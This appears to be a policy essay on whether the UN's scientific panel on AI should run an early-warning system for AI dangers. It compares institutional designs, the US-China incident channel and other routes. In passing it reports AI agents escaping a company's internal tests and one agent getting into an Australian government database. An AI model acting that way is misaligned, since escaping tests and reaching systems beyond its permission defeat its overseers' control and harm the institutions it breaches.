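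The Panel has 40 members from 37 countries and no security rules, so reviewing secret findings would be awkward. The Panel could ask a few members to review them, but the Assembly would probably have to approve this explicitly before governments trusted the arrangement.

### A council of governments

Robert Trager, a contributor to the Carnegie paper, later helped design a single body that would include both scientists and governments. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, April 2025) set out the plan while governments were still negotiating the resolution.

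| Body | Members | Main tasks | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Advisory Council | 40 states, serving three-year terms | Approve the experts and the annual report | Three times a year |
| AI Expert Committee | 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government | Write the annual report and oversee the working groups | Monthly |
| Four working groups | 15 to 20 specialists each, at most three of them with ties to industry | Report every six months, and on urgent topics in between | Every two weeks |

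The General Assembly would elect the states with regional balance in mind, but the leading AI countries would normally have seats. One working group would cover capabilities and risks, and the others would cover AI's impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. The risk group could propose thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Britain's institute would be the group's vice-chair on behalf of the other institutes. This would give the people who test models a direct route into the UN, which they lack today.

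Governments on the council could change the experts' annual report only by a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if all 40 members voted. One or two countries therefore could not weaken a sentence by holding out, as they can at the IPCC. Any state that disagreed could add a footnote. But the finished report would also need a two-thirds majority if the council could not reach consensus, so 14 states could block it. A bloc too small to amend a passage about its own companies could therefore press for changes by threatening to block the whole report.

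Urgent warnings would avoid this danger. The chair of a working group would choose the topics for special reports, and the group could publish a preliminary draft as soon as it had approved the text, without asking the council. This is the design's best feature for early warning, because a council that met every four months and had to approve each alert would delay alerts by two months on average, unless it could also meet or vote in between.

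The Assembly adopted neither the council nor the fixed working groups. Governments could still decide on alerts in another body, but the Global Dialogue meets too rarely for that. The Security Council can meet within hours and make binding decisions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. A government may know things about its own companies that no scientist knows, but it may also have the strongest motive to keep them secret.

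### What the Global Dialogue agreed

Experts had raised the idea of an alert system before governments met. According to The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report*, participants at a 2025 meeting in Athens discussed early-warning protocols, secure ways to share information, and ways to link incident data to regulators. The NYU Center on International Cooperation urged the Dialogue to adopt a step-by-step roadmap in its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026). According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, planned to launch a proposed global compact on extreme AI risks in Geneva on the Dialogue's opening day.

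The Dialogue on 6 and 7 July drew more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). Its Co-Chairs saw views converging in four areas, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build real capacity;
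- gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI;
- governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to cooperate.

None of the four is an alert function, which is unsurprising. The meeting lasted two days, many delegations cared most about getting access to AI at all, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew what its agents were doing.

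More specific proposals followed the Hugging Face breach. At the Security Council in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a notification system for AI incidents that matter to global security, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted critical infrastructure operators included in secure channels for sharing information about threats. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share full records of what their agents had done. As Xinhua reported them, these proposals covered what to share but not who would decide that a danger deserved an alert. That question remained open after a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. Guterres asked governments there to develop a multilateral framework within a year, with more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

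The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair it. Under the resolution, they must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The results will go to the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. A government that wants the UN to send alerts could make its case in those consultations.

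### Telling everyone or telling a few

Finance officials have run a confidential warning exercise since the 2008 financial crisis. That year the G20, a group of large economies, asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to look for unlikely events that could do enormous damage. The IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023) explains that the two bodies look for weaknesses that could trigger a crisis and for policies that would reduce the danger, but do not try to predict crises.

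Twice a year, they present their findings in private to about 50 ministers and central bank governors. The IMF's *Provisional Agenda* (2025) allotted an hour and three-quarters to the October 2025 session.

The privacy allows frank discussion. In the private exercise of April 2013, IMF staff described what might go wrong when central banks began to withdraw their emergency support for the economy. A month later, the US Federal Reserve hinted that it would buy fewer bonds, and investors pulled money out of emerging markets. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the IMF's public report on financial stability discussed this danger only afterwards. The office mentions several such successes for the private exercise but does not say how many of the dangers it warned about did not occur.

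However, fewer than a third of the IMF's member countries have direct access to the presentations of those warnings, and even in those countries most senior officials do not learn what was said. If a UN exercise left out the same share of its 193 members, nearly 130 governments would get no direct warning, many of them in countries without their own AI safety institute.

Who clears a presentation in advance seems to affect how much discussion it prompts. A temporary team prepares the IMF's presentation, skipping the usual internal review and answering to a single senior official. The Financial Stability Board first sends its presentation to a committee of members, who can object. Officials told the evaluators that the IMF's presentation was thought-provoking and that the Board's prompted less discussion, partly because many listeners had already seen the material. The IMF also chose more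 unusual topics, which probably explains some of the difference.

The case for secrecy is weaker in AI than in finance. A public warning about a shaky bank can start the run that destroys it, but AI agents do not become more dangerous because people know they escaped from a test. Secrecy makes sense when publication would help an attacker, as with the weaknesses that AI models found in cryptography. In such cases the sender could first warn the people who can fix the problem and set a date for telling everyone else. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days. A fixed date would also stop a government from keeping a warning secret just because it is embarrassing.

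### From alert to action

An alert is of little use unless its recipients know what they are expected to do. In the earlier imaginary test, where a model helped novices take over a simulated water plant, the evidence could justify four actions as it grew stronger.

| Action | When it would make sense | Who has the legal power |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | After the first experiment | The European Commission, for models on the EU market; Chinese regulators, before a public launch in China |
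| Notice to water companies | After a second laboratory repeats the result | Anyone may send one; some national authorities can order companies to act on it |
| Delayed release | If the developer cannot reliably block such requests | The European Commission and Chinese regulators, each in their own market |
| Emergency consultation | If an attack on real plants has begun or seems close | Any member of the Security Council, or the Secretary-General, can ask for a meeting |

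Under EU law, an alert from scientists can already lead a regulator to investigate. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel, separate from the UN's, which can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk in the EU. The alert must give facts and reasons. The Commission may then demand documents and test the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Britain's institute, by contrast, tests models by agreement with their developers.

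Notifying water companies is the easiest of the four actions because it needs no legal order. Since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of national contact points for serious cyber incidents, and an AI alert could go to the same contacts. Making companies act on a notice is harder. Under the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, national authorities can give binding instructions to essential operators, including large water suppliers. The US cybersecurity agency can issue emergency directives to civilian federal agencies, but it can only advise a city's water company.

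A delay is the most contentious step, and the legal powers to order one have gaps. The European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory in California. California's SB 53 requires reports but gives the state no power to postpone a release. In China, providers of AI services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch, and regulators can suspend services that break the rules. The water plant's safety could therefore depend on where the developer had its offices and where it planned to sell.

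At the UN, only the Security Council could order a delay that bound every country. It would first have to determine that a threat to peace exists, and it would need nine votes and no veto. An emergency meeting could produce a more modest result, such as getting the developer's government to confirm what the model can do. That might be enough for other governments to use their own powers.

### Can scientists sound an alarm and stay neutral?

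Many scientists would rather let others issue warnings. Pouget and colleagues want assessments to be "policy-neutral", so that scientists keep their credibility and stay out of global politics. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the Panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". A warning puts that neutrality at risk because people hear it as a demand for action. Scientists who have publicly warned of a danger also have a personal stake in being proved right.

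The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made no recommendations in its September brief, yet UN News ran the headline "UN panel calls for stronger safeguards" on a story that Global Issues republished. The journalists were not entirely to blame, because the Panel's press release quoted one member, Qinghua Lu, as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Two days later, Delangue warned the Security Council against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions about AI. He did not accuse the Panel of this, but a sceptical minister could easily make that accusation.

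Defenders of alarms answer that silence also has consequences. The Panel's evidence dilemma, described in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), is one reason not to wait for proof. Philosophers of science have long pointed out that nobody can say how much evidence is enough without considering how bad each kind of mistake would be. On this view, neither speaking nor waiting is neutral, and a scientist who waits for certainty has in effect decided that missing a real danger is better than raising a false alarm.

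This argument is sound, but scientists need not decide how bad the mistakes would be. Governments could do that in advance by setting the thresholds and the action that follows each one. The Panel would then report whether the evidence had reached a threshold. Astronomers did much the same with the asteroid 2024 YR4, and few people accused them of campaigning. The Panel would still have to make some judgements, such as whether a simulated water plant resembles a real one closely enough.

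A free-form warning like the September brief is harder to defend in this way because the Panel chose its subject, timing and wording. The Panel could reduce the suspicion by also announcing when a danger turns out to be smaller than it first appeared.

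## Would the main AI powers cooperate, and is the UN the right home?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to alert each other to serious AI incidents, but the US government rejects any role for the UN in governing AI. A UN mechanism could still do useful work with public evidence and information that companies volunteer, but without US help it would seldom learn of a dangerous model before the public did. So the UN is better suited to checking warnings and passing them on than to detecting dangers itself.

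### The vote of February 2026

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the United States had asked for the vote and that its representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted". She called both the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

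The complaint about regulation does not apply to the Panel, which cannot make or recommend rules. The point about competition is more serious, because a warning that names an American model could drive customers away from its developer, and the details might help a Chinese rival. A government that sees AI as a contest between powers will want to control when such a warning goes out.

The US objection also came late. In August 2025 the United States let the Panel's founding resolution pass without a vote. That same morning it forced a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The objection became public a month later at the Security Council (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). In February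 2026 the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

American scientists still sit on the Panel. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) names two, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired professor at the University of Colorado. They serve in a personal capacity, so they do not need their government's approval.

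### What other governments want

China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted for the appointments, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. They did so for different reasons.

Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and 15 other countries, called the Panel's independence and scientific excellence "essential to its legitimacy". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, asked for international frameworks that guarantee those countries a fair part in governing AI. In August 2025, Iraq had warned more bluntly on the bloc's behalf that the group's "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations did not mean it had given up its priorities, above all help with building AI skills and infrastructure.

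China supports the UN route but also wants to deal directly with Washington. In May 2026 its foreign ministry said that the two "leading AI powers" needed to work together on developing and governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Russia voted for the Panel but wants each state to control AI in its own way, so it would probably tolerate an advisory body but resist one that could demand information. Ukraine also supports the Panel, although it objected to the Russian nominee.

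In the UN's summaries of the two Assembly meetings, no delegation asks for an alert system. The 117 governments in favor voted for a panel that writes reports, and some of them might object to one that issues alerts about their own companies.

### Why the United States and China matter most

The Panel's figures of 75 and 15 per cent refer to where the 500 largest known computing clusters were located in 2025. Onmanorama (2026) also gives the Panel's count of notable AI models for that year.

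| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest known clusters | 75 per cent | 15 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Notable models produced in 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |

The United States had five times as much of this computing power as China but produced fewer than twice as many notable models. A mechanism without China would miss about a third of the models, but a smaller share of the computing power. A mechanism with neither country would cover about one model in eight.

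The location of the computers matters because it gives a government legal power over them. Congress can pass a law requiring a company in California to open its records, but the UN cannot. The count leaves out secret clusters, so the real distribution may differ somewhat.

American cooperation would be harder to replace than Chinese cooperation. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) mentions Qwen and DeepSeek as important examples. Anyone with enough computing power can test these models. The leading American models mostly stay on their developers' computers, where outsiders can study them only on the developers' terms.

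### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls that gap remarkable while incidents were increasing. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume the talks. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

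Five days later, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. China's State Council published almost the same sentence with "AI" instead of "SI", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows.

The two governments have said little about how the channel will work. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody knew which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said, though, that he expected the two countries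 to exchange good practice in testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the presidents met in Shenzhen later in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

Specialists mostly advise keeping US-China talks narrow. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want a modest exchange on shared technical dangers such as cyberattacks that excludes export controls and open-source policy. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, model their proposal on an agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow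 and both sides benefit.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has a single institution that can test models, act on national security and reach the top leadership. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as a constraint on the talks, separate from mistrust. If Beijing sent the US Treasury an urgent message about a runaway AI agent, officials there would first have to find someone who could assess it.

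The channel leaves out the other 191 members of the UN. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database, a message from the United States to China would not have helped Australia. Still, the United States proposed this channel. It evidently accepts that governments should warn each other about AI, but objects to doing so through the UN.

### The other routes

Governments have at least five more arrangements in hand or under discussion.

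| Route | Who takes part | What information moves | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue | All 193 member states | Published research and reports | No country |
| US-China channel | Two governments | Alerts about serious incidents, and testing practice | The other 191 UN members |
| White House Accord | The US government and American companies | Auditors' findings on companies' internal controls | Other governments and Chinese developers |
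| Manchester Compact, a British proposal | G20 members, if they agree | Disclosures of risks and incidents | About half of the UN's members |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as China proposed it in 2025 | Countries that choose to join | Technology, skills and common rules | Probably the United States |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine founding countries and the EU | Testing methods and some joint results | China and most developing countries |
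| G7 and OECD reporting | Companies that volunteer | Public descriptions of how they manage risk | Companies that stay silent |

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 could allow the closest scrutiny inside the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor inside OpenAI in May 2026 might have seen the first signs of trouble and asked why nobody had stopped the tests. But the commitments are voluntary, and the steps Reuters describes cover only the companies' internal controls, so a hospital in Kenya would get no warning from them that it was in danger.

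Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The G20's great advantage is that the United States, China and Russia all belong to it, but it works by consensus, so any of them could block the text. About half of the UN's members would have no voice in it, even through the European Union or the African Union.

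China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Its emphasis on sharing technology would appeal to the Group of 77, which has asked for this. As a warning body, it would have the opposite weakness to the White House Accord, because an American developer would be unlikely to send evidence of a dangerous failure to an organization in Shanghai.

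The network of AI safety institutes has the best technical staff of the seven. It began in November 2024, and its founders included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. Its members have tested some models together to compare their methods. Late in 2025 they dropped the word "safety" from the network's name, which suggests how careful they have to be. The network is probably the least contentious way for a UN mechanism to reach American government experts.

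The OECD collects companies' answers to a questionnaire based on the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. About 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, responded in the first round in 2025. Their answers describe general practice, so they are of little use in an emergency. But the G7 has unusual access to company leaders. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the heads of frontier AI companies joined the leaders' table at the G7 summit in Évian, France.

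### The case for the UN

Most of these groups could keep a warning to themselves, and a country outside them would have no right to complain. A UN alert would reach every government, including those that cannot test a model. Most UN members sent delegations to the July Dialogue.

A small group of capable states could reach everyone without the UN by publishing its alerts. Americans, for example, can still read WHO's alerts although their government has left WHO. But the group would decide when to publish and which dangers counted, and its members might not think to warn about a failure that occurs mainly in Swahili or Bengali.

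Legitimacy is a stronger argument for the UN. China would have reason to doubt an American warning about a Chinese model, and the US would have similar reason to doubt a Chinese warning about an American one. A finding by scientists from both countries and many others would be harder to dismiss. This idea has some support in China. The Fudan University article argues that a UN assessment can reduce the information gap between countries, and calls for unified channels for reporting incidents. The report that Qiao and colleagues led also recommends that countries make their safety tests comparable and coordinate incident reports. Neither text is a Chinese government statement, but prominent Chinese institutions would be unlikely to publish such proposals if the government strongly disliked them.

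Receiving warnings would not in itself give developing countries power. In July, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, was asked how the UN could give them more than "a performative seat at the table". She began with a concession: "The UN is always the sum of 193 member states" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

### The case against the UN

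Baerbock's answer also explains why the UN is slow. Before the first Dialogue, the NYU Center on International Cooperation warned that it must not become two days of scripted national statements, and proposed a global framework for evaluating frontier AI as one result of the first two meetings. The four areas of agreement from the first meeting did not include such a framework. The Next Web's *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* calls it an open question whether a process modelled on climate assessments can keep pace with AI.

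The best reply is that governments need to agree on the rules only once. WHO has nearly as many members as the UN, but it could act within days on Ebola in 2026 because its members had agreed years earlier on who would decide. However, negotiating such rules for AI could take years, and the technology would keep advancing in the meantime.

Funding is a harder problem. The Panel has no budget of its own, and Oweke describes UN agencies competing for shrinking donations, even lobbying governments to strengthen one agency's mandate at another's expense. They would compete over an alert office too. The office could be small, perhaps a few dozen people, but it would need staff on duty every night of the year, which is difficult to promise on voluntary contributions. Relying on a few rich donors would also create a political problem, and the Fudan article calls for their support to bring "shared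 ownership".

Leaks are another risk, because anything the UN sends to 193 governments will reach their intelligence services and probably the newspapers. The UN could limit the damage by never holding the most dangerous details, but a cautious developer might still prefer to tell only its own government, so the UN seems bound to miss some information.

Politics would affect the mechanism wherever it was based. At the UN, American officials could dismiss an alert about an American model as the work of a body they had voted against. But the US-China channel depends on two leaders, either of whom could let it lapse during a trade dispute, whereas no single government can abolish the Panel.

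The hardest objection to answer is that the Panel is not allowed to assess military AI. Armed forces often use versions of commercial models, so a civilian warning might help them too. But if an AI agent failed inside a military network, the Panel would have no mandate to investigate, and the two governments most likely to know about the failure would be reluctant to discuss it at the UN.

### What the UN could do without Washington

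No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so the United States could not by itself stop the other members from adding an alert function. It could withhold money, data and the help of its own experts, though how much that mattered would depend on the danger.

| Danger | Could the UN learn of it in time without US government help? |
|---|---|
| A flaw in a model with public weights | Probably, if it paid independent laboratories to test the model soon after release |
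| Criminal use of a popular American model | Partly, from victims, researchers and the developer's own reports |
| A dangerous ability in an unreleased American model | Only if the developer or a foreign institute shared the finding |
| Agents escaping from a company's internal test | Only if the company spoke up, or after the agents had attacked someone |

People most want an early warning for the last two rows, and for these the mechanism would depend on companies. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both asked the Security Council for better ways to report incidents, and their companies could start by sending the UN the notices they already publish or give to customers. The companies might hesitate to go further if American officials disapproved, since the US government is a large customer and their regulator.

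Other governments also have some influence. A health ministry buying an AI system could require the supplier to report serious failures to both the ministry and the UN. One small country would achieve little by asking for this, but if dozens of governments put the clause in their contracts, a supplier that refused it would lose a lot of business. Britain's institute could also ask developers for permission to pass on a short summary when it finds something alarming in an American model.

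These arrangements may have to last for some time. The present Panel's term ends in February 2029, about three weeks after Trump's.
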